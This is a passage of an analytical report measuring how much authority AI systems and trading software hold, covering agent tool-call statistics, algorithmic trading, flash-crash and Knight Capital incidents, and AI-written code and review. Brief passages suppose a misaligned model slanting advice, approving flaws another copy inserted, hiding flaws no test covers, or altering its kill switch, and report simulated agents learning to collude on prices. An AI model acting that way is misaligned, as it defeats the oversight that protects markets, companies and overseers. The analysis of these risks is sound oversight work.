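Another simplification probably makes the rise in action tools look smaller than it was. For servers created before October 2025, Stein collected descriptions only once, at the start of that month. A server that started as read-only and added action tools in the summer would therefore count as offering them from its first download.

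According to Stein, the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. In one check that supports this concern, software and IT made up 90 percent of server downloads but about 80 percent of recorded uses on Smithery between January and August 2025.

The paper's figures for individual countries are inconsistent. Its main text attributes about half of downloads to the United States and 5 percent to China. A table gives 49.7 and 11 percent, while the conclusion gives 57 and 5 percent. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the table covers all types of tools and the main text covers servers with action tools. All the country data comes from PyPI, a software repository with mostly Western users, so it is weak evidence about China. It suggests that the United States accounts for about half of these PyPI downloads, or somewhat more.

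### Records of what agents do

A developer that runs the models can see agents calling their tools, which is much closer to actual use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single requests by a model to use a tool). The calls came from the public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude models. Claude judged from the context of each call what the agent was doing, how risky it was and whether a person was involved.

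By Claude's estimate, 80 percent of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73 percent. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared to be irreversible.

That 0.8 percent is about 8,000 irreversible calls in the sample, and roughly 270,000 calls showed no sign of a person. The published figures don't show how many calls were in both groups, so the number could be anywhere from zero to all 8,000. If irreversible actions were as likely as any others to show signs of a person, about 2,200 of them would have shown none.

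The rate also depends on whether one counts tool calls or whole tasks. If every task took 125 tool calls and only the last was irreversible, the rate would be 0.8 percent of tool calls, even though every task would end with an irreversible action. An irreversible action, such as Anthropic's example of an email to a customer, is not necessarily serious. An agent that cut off a hospital's power for an hour could do far more harm, even though someone could switch the power back on.

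The 73 percent figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgements, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes detected a person where there was none. If one in ten of its detections were wrong, the true share would be about 66 percent. A person can also be in the loop "in some way" without approving each action, so the 73 percent doesn't measure the share of actions at step 2 of the four-step scale.

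Other errors could run in the opposite direction. A customer's staff might review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests, and some may have been simulations. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying records, so they validated Claude's labels against internal data where they could. An independent model might have made different mistakes, but it would have lacked the same context. The records also don't cover agents that run on other developers' models.

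Human oversight seems to decrease as tasks get more complex. Claude classified 87 percent of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, compared with 67 percent for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give the AI more independence.

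Records from Claude Code fit the second explanation, since experienced users let it act without approval about twice as often as new users did. The median period of independent work lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 percent of periods grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

People who deploy agents report tighter limits. Stein cites a survey in which 68 percent of respondents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened. How strict that limit is depends on what the agent can do, since ten steps may be few for searching documents but are enough to delete a database.

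Nearly half the tool calls in Anthropic's sample concerned software engineering, but this share varies widely by source. In Stein's comparison of several products, computer and mathematical work accounted for 6.5 percent of activity on Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024, about 36 percent on Claude's chat service in late 2025, and 92 percent of tool downloads. These occupations employ only about 2 percent of the world's workers. The most detailed evidence about agents therefore comes largely from programmers, who can test an agent's work more easily than most people can.

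### The June 2026 Economic Index and after

Anthropic also publishes an Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its models. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classified 77 percent of business use through the API as automation, compared with about 50 percent on its chat service. Automation here means that people delegate a task with little further input, which does not necessarily give the model much authority. A request to translate a document counts, even if the user only reads the translation.

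In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic reports that chat transcripts no longer fully capture what people do with Claude, because people increasingly use it for long tasks in agent products. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself, sessions in Claude Code scored an average of 0.37 points higher than those in chat and Cowork, a product for general office tasks. The edition does not update the estimates of safeguards, human involvement or irreversible actions.

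About two-thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more of the same kinds of task. To produce a blog post or article, the median user of chat or Cowork went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. Much of the difference remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. This supports the view that autonomy depends heavily on product design as well as what a model can do.

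The same edition includes a survey that comes a little closer to measuring dependence. Anthropic linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to their usage records and found that people who delegated more were about as likely as others to say they were learning more with AI. But people can misjudge their own skills, and Anthropic acknowledges that the data doesn't rule out skill erosion. The sample is also unusual, since about 30 percent of respondents work in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4 percent of US workers.

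Anthropic's own workforce is a more extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. That ratio may overstate how much the agents were doing, because they spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's report on the same study, *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* If the six hours include waiting, agents were active for about 1.2 hours for each hour an employee worked.

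Even so, people were struggling to keep up with their agents' output. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all of it, so someone who set aside four hours of a 40-hour week could read only a fifth.

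## How much financial trading do algorithms and learning systems decide?

Trading firms stopped reviewing every decision their software made long before offices had AI agents. On a large stock exchange, software can place and cancel an order in less time than a person needs to read it, so requiring a person to approve each order would end much of today's trading. Software has probably had more authority in finance, and for longer, than in most other critical functions. How much of that authority belongs to AI depends on which programs count as AI.

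### One order, from decision to execution

Suppose a pension fund buys 500,000 shares in a supermarket chain. The order might go through these steps:

1. An analyst studies the company. A language model may summarise its accounts, and a learning system may forecast its sales.
2. A portfolio manager decides to buy. At some funds, a learning system or a hand-written formula makes this choice.
3. Software with hand-written rules checks that the order is within the fund's limits.
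4. A broker's execution algorithm splits the order into small pieces and spreads them over the day.
5. A routing program, either hand-written or partly fitted to data, sends each piece to an exchange.
6. Another firm's high-frequency program sells the fund some shares and replaces them within seconds.
7. The exchange's software matches buyers with sellers by fixed rules, usually best price first and then earliest order.

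The execution algorithm in step 4 can be very simple. A common kind is designed to match the day's average price by trading in proportion to the rest of the market. For an order of Q shares, it buys Q × v shares in the next half hour, where v is the fraction of the day's trading forecast for that period. If v is 12 percent, it buys 60,000 of the fund's 500,000 shares. An engineer can write this formula by hand and use a learning system to forecast v, so a broker could fairly describe the same product as AI or as a simple formula.

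Three kinds of trading are often grouped together. In algorithmic execution, a person chooses what to buy and how much, and software chooses when and where to trade. In high-frequency trading, software also chooses what to buy and sell, within limits set by its owner, and usually holds each position very briefly. With machine-chosen positions, a model chooses what a fund should own, perhaps for months, though a person might still place the orders by phone.

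Most execution algorithms and high-frequency programs are at step 3 or 4 of the four-step scale, since they act without approval for each order. A model that chooses positions could be at any step. Trading volume is a particularly poor measure of how much these models decide, because a model that rearranges a fund's holdings once a quarter may control billions of dollars while generating very little trading.

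### Shares of trading volume

Regulators, exchanges and central banks have counted different things in different years. The US figure below comes from a 2010 concept release on equity market structure by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The European figure comes from a 2014 study by the European Securities and Markets Authority. The Indian figure is the exchange's own, as given in the Business Standard editorial *Trading with machine*. The foreign exchange estimate comes from a 2020 report by the Markets Committee of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own.

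| Market | Share of trading | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| US equities | 50 percent or more | High-frequency trading, typical estimates in 2010 |
| European equities | 24 to 43 percent | High-frequency trading by value, 2013 |
| Indian equities, National Stock Exchange | about 54 percent | All algorithmic trading by value, February 2025 |
| Foreign exchange, spot market | 10 to 20 percent | Execution algorithms only, 2020 |

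Only the Indian figure is at all recent. The European figure depends heavily on the method. It is 24 percent when only firms whose main business is high-frequency trading are counted, which leaves out investment banks that also do it. It rises to 43 percent when the count covers everyone who changes or cancels orders very quickly, though this probably includes some traders who aren't high-frequency traders. The foreign exchange figure is low partly because it excludes the programs that banks and high-frequency firms use to quote prices.

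In India, people rather than algorithms accounted for most of the value of ordinary share trading until the 2023–24 financial year. It was the last part of the exchange where they did. According to Business Standard, algorithms had already dominated trading in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price) for most of a decade.

Brokers and market-research firms often claim that algorithms carry out 60 to 75 percent of US share trading. This range is hard to trace to any one measurement. A likely source is TABB Group, a consultancy that in 2009 attributed 73 percent of US share volume to high-frequency firms and later put the figure for that year at 61 percent. If so, people are repeating an old estimate of high-frequency trading as a current estimate of all algorithmic trading, and sometimes of AI trading.

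The range could also come from counting trades differently, because every trade has two sides. If algorithms place a fraction a of the orders that trade, and orders are matched at random, the fraction of trades with an algorithm on at least one side is 1 − (1 − a)². A market where algorithms place 50 percent of these orders could therefore be correctly reported as either 50 or 75 percent algorithmic.

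On either explanation, the 60 to 75 percent figure combines hand-written rules with learning systems in unknown proportions, so it does not measure AI's share of trading. The estimates it seems to come from also predate ChatGPT by more than a decade.

### What financial firms report about AI

Surveys of firms cover AI use but rarely count trades. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports answers from 118 firms surveyed by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The firms reported that 55 percent of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2 percent were fully autonomous.

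The survey also gives a figure of 24 percent for semi-autonomous uses, in which the system makes a range of decisions but is designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. As the Bank words it, this is 24 percent of the 55 percent, or about 13 percent of all uses, though people often quote it as 24 percent of all uses.

A fraud filter that checks every card payment and a tool that sorts job applications each count as one use. Firms rated 62 percent of their uses as low materiality, meaning they had little effect on customers or the firm's finances, and 16 percent as high. AI in British finance in 2024 mostly consisted of specialised learning systems. The most common technique was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees into one prediction and accounted for 32 percent of uses, compared with 10 percent for transformers, the design behind language models.

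The two regulators published the next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents. Generative AI, which includes language models, made up 56 percent of reported AI systems. The most comparable figure from 2024 is 17 percent, for foundation models (large general models that firms adapt to many tasks).

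Firms in the full survey reported these uses of agents, and one firm could report several:

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act on their own but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The headline figures of 2 percent in the two editions can't be compared, because the 2024 figure is a share of AI uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms, about two of the 105. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also notes that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between editions, and that the results describe the participating firms rather than the whole sector.

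The 46 percent deserves more attention than the 2 percent, because an agent that acts within predefined rules may need nobody's approval for individual actions, and those rules could be very tight or very loose. Firms are much more cautious about using agents for trading. No more than 9 percent, or about nine firms, expected to use them to execute trades, even counting plans for the coming year.

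Nine firms could still do a lot of trading. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) reports that the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43 percent of all reported AI systems and 62 percent of the high-materiality ones. The nine firms' share of trading is much larger than their share of firms if they include a few of these ten, and smaller if they include none.

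凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Financial Times report, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that say they do not let AI decide trades. This can only be true if AI is defined narrowly, because in 2024 Bridgewater launched a fund of about $2 billion that, Bloomberg reported at the time, would base its decisions mainly on machine learning. The firms probably mean that no language model or agent may trade on its own judgement, which does not imply that people make all the decisions.

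### Evidence from outside Britain

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) covers 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions. Of these organisations, 352 are financial firms, and the rest are AI vendors and regulators. Among the financial firms, 52 percent were adopting agents: 29 percent were still running pilots and 23 percent had gone further.

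The 52 percent figure mostly reflects financial technology companies, which made up 203 of the 352 firms that responded. Of these companies, 57 percent were adopting agents, compared with 45 percent of traditional institutions. The lower figure is probably a better guide to the financial system, because traditional institutions handle far more money. Even 45 percent may be too high, since the firms judged their own progress, and many reported mature use of agents or generative AI while spending less than $100,000 a year on AI.

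Four of the five most common uses were in the back office, led by process automation at 79 percent. The survey's headline results include little about trading and don't show what the agents may do without approval. Sixty percent of traditional institutions worried about losing human oversight and the skills that go with it, compared with 42 percent of regulators.

A smaller survey, by Hong Kong's securities regulator, is more relevant to markets. It covered 20 large institutions in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that six of them, or 30 percent, used agents in their business. The uses included some "trading-related activities", which could mean anything from drafting a note about a trade to placing it. The survey also found that 90 percent of the institutions had connected AI tools to their internal systems.

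### How similar strategies could move together

Markets can usually absorb one program's mistakes. The danger is greater when many programs make the same mistake at once. Suppose N firms each place orders that vary by a typical amount σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two firms' orders, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The typical size of their combined order is then

σ × √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)).

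When 100 firms trade independently, most of their buying and selling cancels out, and their combined order is typically about 10 times the size of one firm's. If the correlation between each pair of firms' orders (ρ) rises to 0.25, the combined order is typically about 51 times the size of one firm's, even though no firm is trading more than before.

Shared data, shared training methods or copies of the same model could all raise ρ. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech given as deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed how agents are changing markets, and FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes the warning that agents responding alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr raised the same possibility in November 2026, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to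 financial system*. Both officials were describing what could happen, but the best evidence about real markets comes from older and simpler software.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what traders call the flash crash. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, explained it in a joint report that September. A fund company had begun selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its execution algorithm was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

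High-frequency programs bought some of these contracts and then rapidly sold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. With a 9 percent target, it would sell 900 contracts if 10,000 changed hands in a minute, but 4,500 if programs passing contracts back and forth raised the volume to 50,000, even though there were hardly any new buyers.

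The Dow Jones index fell by about 9 percent during the day, and a few shares briefly traded at a penny. The futures exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and its price steadied and began to recover. The regulators' account is incomplete, because US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. Still, the programs could contribute to the crash just by reacting to one another, without being intelligent or even similar.

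A software deployment error, not herding, caused the 2012 loss at Knight Capital, a US brokerage. On 1 August, Knight switched on new order-routing software, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. An old, unused function on that server started running again and kept sending orders that had already been filled. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million.

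Knight's staff had little idea what was going wrong. Its systems had sent 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. As the losses mounted, the staff intervened and made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, which made those servers fail in the same way. Knight's routing program was at step 4 in practice.

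### Learning to collude

Learning systems might find trading strategies that nobody wrote. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut prices too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs could communicate only through their prices.

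*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, applies the idea to financial markets. It appears to be the Wharton study that 凤凰网 mentions. The paper simulates traders who have private information about what an asset is worth. If they compete by trading heavily, the price soon reflects what they know and their profits shrink, so they all earn more if each trades less.

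The simulated traders learned this restraint in two ways. In some conditions, they learned to punish a rival by trading aggressively after a price movement suggested that another trader had done so. In others, they shared a flaw in how they learned. A program that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck would stop trying such trades, and when all the programs had this bias, they all ended up trading cautiously. A law against agreements between traders would be hard to apply to either case, especially the second.

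The main objection is that simulations leave out much that makes collusion difficult, such as new competitors and changing conditions. Some evidence comes from real businesses, though not from trading. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers inferred adoption from pricing patterns, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

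Language models may have the same tendency. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents built on these models also settled on high prices in simulated markets, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices were. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, now counts collusion among the risks of autonomous trading agents (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

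### Circuit breakers, position limits and kill switches

Exchanges and regulators already restrict trading software in ways that don't depend on how it works. Circuit breakers, for example, halt trading after a large price movement. In the United States, a fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends the day's trading. These halts occurred four times in March 2020. After the flash crash, regulators also introduced price bands for individual shares, which would prevent most trades at a penny.

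A trading halt gives people time to find out what is happening, whether the cause is a virus, a typing error or a misaligned agent. But traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them after four trading days, two of which had ended early because prices fell so fast.

Position limits cap how much of a contract one trader may hold, and apply mainly to commodity derivatives. They would restrain one very large or very reckless agent. They do much less to prevent herding, because a hundred traders can each stay below the limit while holding the same position. Neither position limits nor circuit breakers would do much to prevent collusion, which may not require unusually large holdings and can produce stable prices.

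A kill switch cancels a program's orders and stops it from sending more. European Union rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have one. A US rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that are plainly wrong or exceed set limits. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under that rule. Such controls are probably the best protection against a faulty or misaligned trading agent, as long as the agent cannot change them. A kill switch also depends on someone recognising the problem, which took Knight most of an hour.

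The Bank of England thinks these safeguards may not be enough. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank was using simulations to study risks from AI, including herding. By June, it was considering circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across the market if AI systems were at fault, Seers (2026) reports for Reuters. In November, its Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when AI agents at different institutions interact, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

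Hall is less convinced that finance needs new rules. In a speech summarised by Legal 500, he argued that delegation is an old problem, as is the risk that people given authority will pursue different aims from those who gave it to them. Banks have long experience of rogue traders, but copies of one model could be used at many banks, and the usual remedy of close supervision is less practical with software that acts thousands of times a minute.

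### What a general-purpose model may do in markets

Specialised software has broad authority to trade, but the published evidence suggests that general-purpose models have very little. In large regulated firms they mostly advise (step 1), though a few firms may let them place trades within fixed rules. Individuals can also connect a language model to any brokerage account that accepts orders from software, and none of these surveys would count that. No published figure suggests that such trading is a noticeable share of any major market.

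This restraint may not last, because regulators are not insisting on it. Breeden said that keeping a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", Seers reports. Hong Kong's regulator wants controls that match an agent's permissions and possible effects, but does not require a person to approve every action, according to HK01. Both positions would allow general-purpose agents to reach step 3, where high-frequency programs have been for years.

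General-purpose models can also affect markets without permission to trade. If thousands of analysts ask the same model what an interest-rate announcement means and get similar answers, their orders may become correlated even though a person approves each one. A misaligned model could exploit this by slanting its advice, although it would have little control over how people acted on it.

Access to trading software would be more useful to an AI agent than permission to place orders. DIGIT reports that coding agents are among the most widely deployed agents in British finance. A bank that bars its agents from placing orders may still let one of them edit the program that places millions of orders.

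## How much software do AI systems write, check and release?

When a coding agent edits a bank's trading program, the edit has to pass through several steps before it reaches the live program. An AI system may carry out any of these steps.

Suppose the bank wants to change how the program handles cancelled orders. A programmer or an agent writes the change in a separate copy of the code, then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main version. Automated tests check that the program still behaves as expected. A reviewer reads the change and asks for corrections or approves it. Once it is approved, somebody merges it into the main version. The bank then releases the new version to the computers that trade, often a few at a time so it can withdraw a faulty version. Many companies have automated the release with hand-written rules, so a merged change that passes the tests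 can go live within minutes.

Almost all the published figures measure how much code AI writes. Who approves the code and who can release it need to be measured separately. If AI writes 90 percent of a company's code but engineers read every line and control the releases, it has little authority over what runs. An agent that writes only 5 percent of the code has more authority if it is allowed to merge and release its own changes.

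### What companies report

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Google put the share at 50 percent in autumn 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026, and says its engineers approve the code.

These percentages depend heavily on what Google counts. In June 2024, four months before Pichai's announcement, Google researchers reported a figure of 50 percent. They measured the characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions as a share of all characters accepted or typed, excluding pasted text.

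The share of lines of code merged to production at Anthropic that the company can attribute to Claude rose from low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Its leaders have also estimated the share at 90 percent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code that may never reach a customer.

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubted, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, that AI was writing 90 percent of Anthropic's code by autumn 2025. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in January that AI wrote 70 to 90 percent of code company-wide. That range is too wide to show how much the share grew between January and May.

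Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that "software" had written about 30 percent of Microsoft's code. That term could include older programs that generate code from templates, as well as AI systems.

| Company and date | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2024 | 50% | Characters accepted from AI suggestions, out of those accepted or typed |
| Google, October 2024 | Over 25% | New code |
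| Microsoft, April 2025 | About 30% | Code in its repositories that "software" wrote |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production and attributed to Claude |

All three companies sell AI coding tools, as does GitHub. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports GitHub's claim that its Copilot tool writes an average of 46 percent of code across all programming languages. That figure covers people who use Copilot, so it is weak evidence about programmers in general.

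A share also doesn't show whether AI is replacing human work or adding to it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If 20 percent of that code didn't come from Claude, it would amount to 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times the engineer's entire output in 2024. Engineers with a coding agent are unlikely to type more by hand than before. More likely, much of the 20 percent comes from other automatic tools or from Claude sessions that Anthropic failed to attribute, and the company acknowledges both problems. If so, the true AI share is higher than 80 percent.

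### Evidence from public code

Independent researchers mostly study GitHub, where anyone can read the public projects. Daniotti and colleagues (2026, *Science*) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python. They applied it to more than 30 million code changes by about 160,000 developers and estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of the functions in US developers' code, with lower shares in other countries.

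The data end in 2024, before coding agents became common, so the estimate is a poor guide to the present. A classifier can also miss AI-written code that a person has edited, or label conventional human code as AI-written. The estimate is still a useful check on the companies' figures, because it is close to Google's for the same period.

Another method is to count the labels that AI agents leave on commits (saved sets of changes). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude Code at 4.5 percent of public commits on GitHub. Such counts are probably too low, because users can switch the label off and code pasted from a chat window has no label.

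Pull requests give some evidence of how often people approve AI-written code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) covers about 456,000 pull requests from five coding agents. Project maintainers accepted these less often than pull requests from people, although the agents worked faster and their changes were simpler. Watanabe and colleagues (2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code. Maintainers accepted 84 percent, and slightly more than half of those were merged without further changes.

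A high acceptance rate doesn't show how closely maintainers checked the code. A 2026 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives some reason to think that careful reviewers would reject more. METR asked maintainers to judge AI-written fixes that had passed the automated tests in a well-known coding benchmark, and the maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half. A company that let agents merge whatever passed those tests would have accepted all of them. The fixes came from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well do better.

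### Why more code may not mean more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each unit of coding activity led to less than half as many releases as before. A July 2026 study of 802 developers by He and colleagues also suggests that extra code need not lead to an equal increase in finished software.

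Part of the explanation is that writing code is only one of the steps. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the overall speedup when only part of a process becomes faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the fraction of the original time spent on the part that improves, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If writing code takes 40 percent of the time it takes to deliver a new feature and agents make it eight times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (0.6 + 0.05) ≈ 1.5 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the process would be only about 1.7 times faster.

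Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck in its own company. It calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

Counts of releases and downloads can leave out useful work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Customers would have noticed fewer failures, but the number of products and downloads might not have changed.

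For critical functions, the shortage of reviewers matters more than the disappointing number of releases. If reviewers can't keep up, a company can delay the extra code, ask them to read faster or have AI do some of the checking.

### AI reviewing AI-written code

Anthropic has automated part of its code review, using Claude to check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chat service.

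Adding Claude as a reviewer helps if people continue to review as carefully as before. Suppose human reviewers catch half of all serious bugs and Claude catches a third, independently of them. Then 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 of the bugs get past both. But if people relax because Claude has already looked, and catch only 20 percent, then 0.8 × 2/3, or about 53 percent, get through. That is slightly worse than the 50 percent that get past careful human review alone.

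The calculation also assumes that Claude is as likely to catch a bug that Claude wrote as one that a person wrote. Models from one developer share training methods and may share blind spots, so the model reviewing the code may misunderstand a requirement in the same way as the model that wrote it. A misaligned model would be a more serious problem, because it might approve a flaw that another copy inserted on purpose. Using a different developer's model as the reviewer would reduce both risks, though probably not remove them.

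Anthropic's results don't establish how well the reviewer handles such cases. Engineers wrote the code themselves in many of those past incidents. The published result also omits the reviewer's false alarm rate, and too many false alarms would lead people to ignore it.

A project's settings determine whether an AI reviewer has any authority. In 2025, GitHub's documentation stated that Copilot's reviews were comments and did not count towards the approvals a project requires before merging a change. A project can therefore use AI review and still require a person's approval. If it requires no human approval, one agent can write a change, another can check it and a script can release it, all at step 4.

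### Operating systems, shared libraries and industrial software

Banks, hospitals and power companies run software they didn't write. Much of it depends on free operating systems such as Linux and on libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. A flaw in a popular library can reach thousands of organisations that have never used a coding agent.

AI-written code has already reached the Linux kernel, the carefully reviewed core of the operating system. In June 2025, the news site LWN reported that the developer Sasha Levin had submitted a small change that a language model had written entirely, including its description, though Levin had reviewed and tested it himself. The maintainer who accepted it later said he hadn't known that a model wrote it, and that the change had accidentally removed a minor instruction that helps performance. Neither he nor Levin had caught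 the mistake before the change was accepted.

The Linux project now lets people contribute code written with AI, but asks them to disclose the tool they used. Only a person may sign the statement accepting legal responsibility for a change. Gentoo, which distributes a version of Linux, barred AI-written contributions in 2024. Neither project can reliably detect AI-written code if a contributor hides its origin, so these rules don't show how much AI-written code either project contains.

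There is even less evidence about industrial software. Siemens sells an assistant that drafts code for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run valves, motors and conveyor belts, but there seems to be no published estimate of how much controller code AI writes. Applying Google's 75 percent to a chemical plant would be a mistake, because controllers there may run the same program for decades and engineers can't easily test a new one on live equipment.

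Bun is a better-documented case. It is a free program that runs other programs written in JavaScript, a language used across the web. Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. In July 2026, Bun became a prominent example of large-scale AI coding when AI agents helped to port it (rewrite it in a different form while keeping its behaviour).

Porting a program suits coding agents because the old version shows what the new one should do. The tests already exist, and agents can run them thousands of times. But people can't supervise a large port by reading all the code. As an illustration, at 300 lines an hour, a fairly brisk pace for careful review, one person would need almost 1,700 hours, or about 42 working weeks, to read 500,000 lines. The practical alternatives are to read the riskiest parts, compare the two versions on many inputs and release the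 new one gradually.

These methods are good at finding accidental differences between the versions but weaker at finding deliberate ones, because a model could hide a flaw by making it appear only under conditions that no test covers. Such a flaw in Bun could affect many other companies' programs and the tool that Anthropic uses to write most of its code.

### AI work on later AI systems

AI developers use coding agents to write ordinary software such as billing pages, and also to prepare training data, run experiments and write the code that trains new models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype measure of this work, the R&D Automation Index.

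The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still directed Claude closely in roughly two-thirds of the work, which was rated AL3. In total, more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

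Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. The models might overrate Claude's contribution, or staff might write more about tasks they gave to Claude than about tasks they did themselves. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI and the lack of a standard method. If the models' bias stayed about the same all year, it would distort the level more than the trend. A rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is probably too large to be only measurement error, but the 26 percent figure deserves little confidence until outsiders can repeat the rating.

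In one Anthropic study, Claude-based agents led research into how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, which measured how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision the agents closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

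Claude's judgement about what to research is harder to assess. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Another copy of Claude judged that Mythos Preview, the best model tested, beat the researcher 64 percent of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If every decision belonged to one of these two groups, researchers would have to be off course in more than about two-thirds of cases for Mythos Preview to beat them overall.

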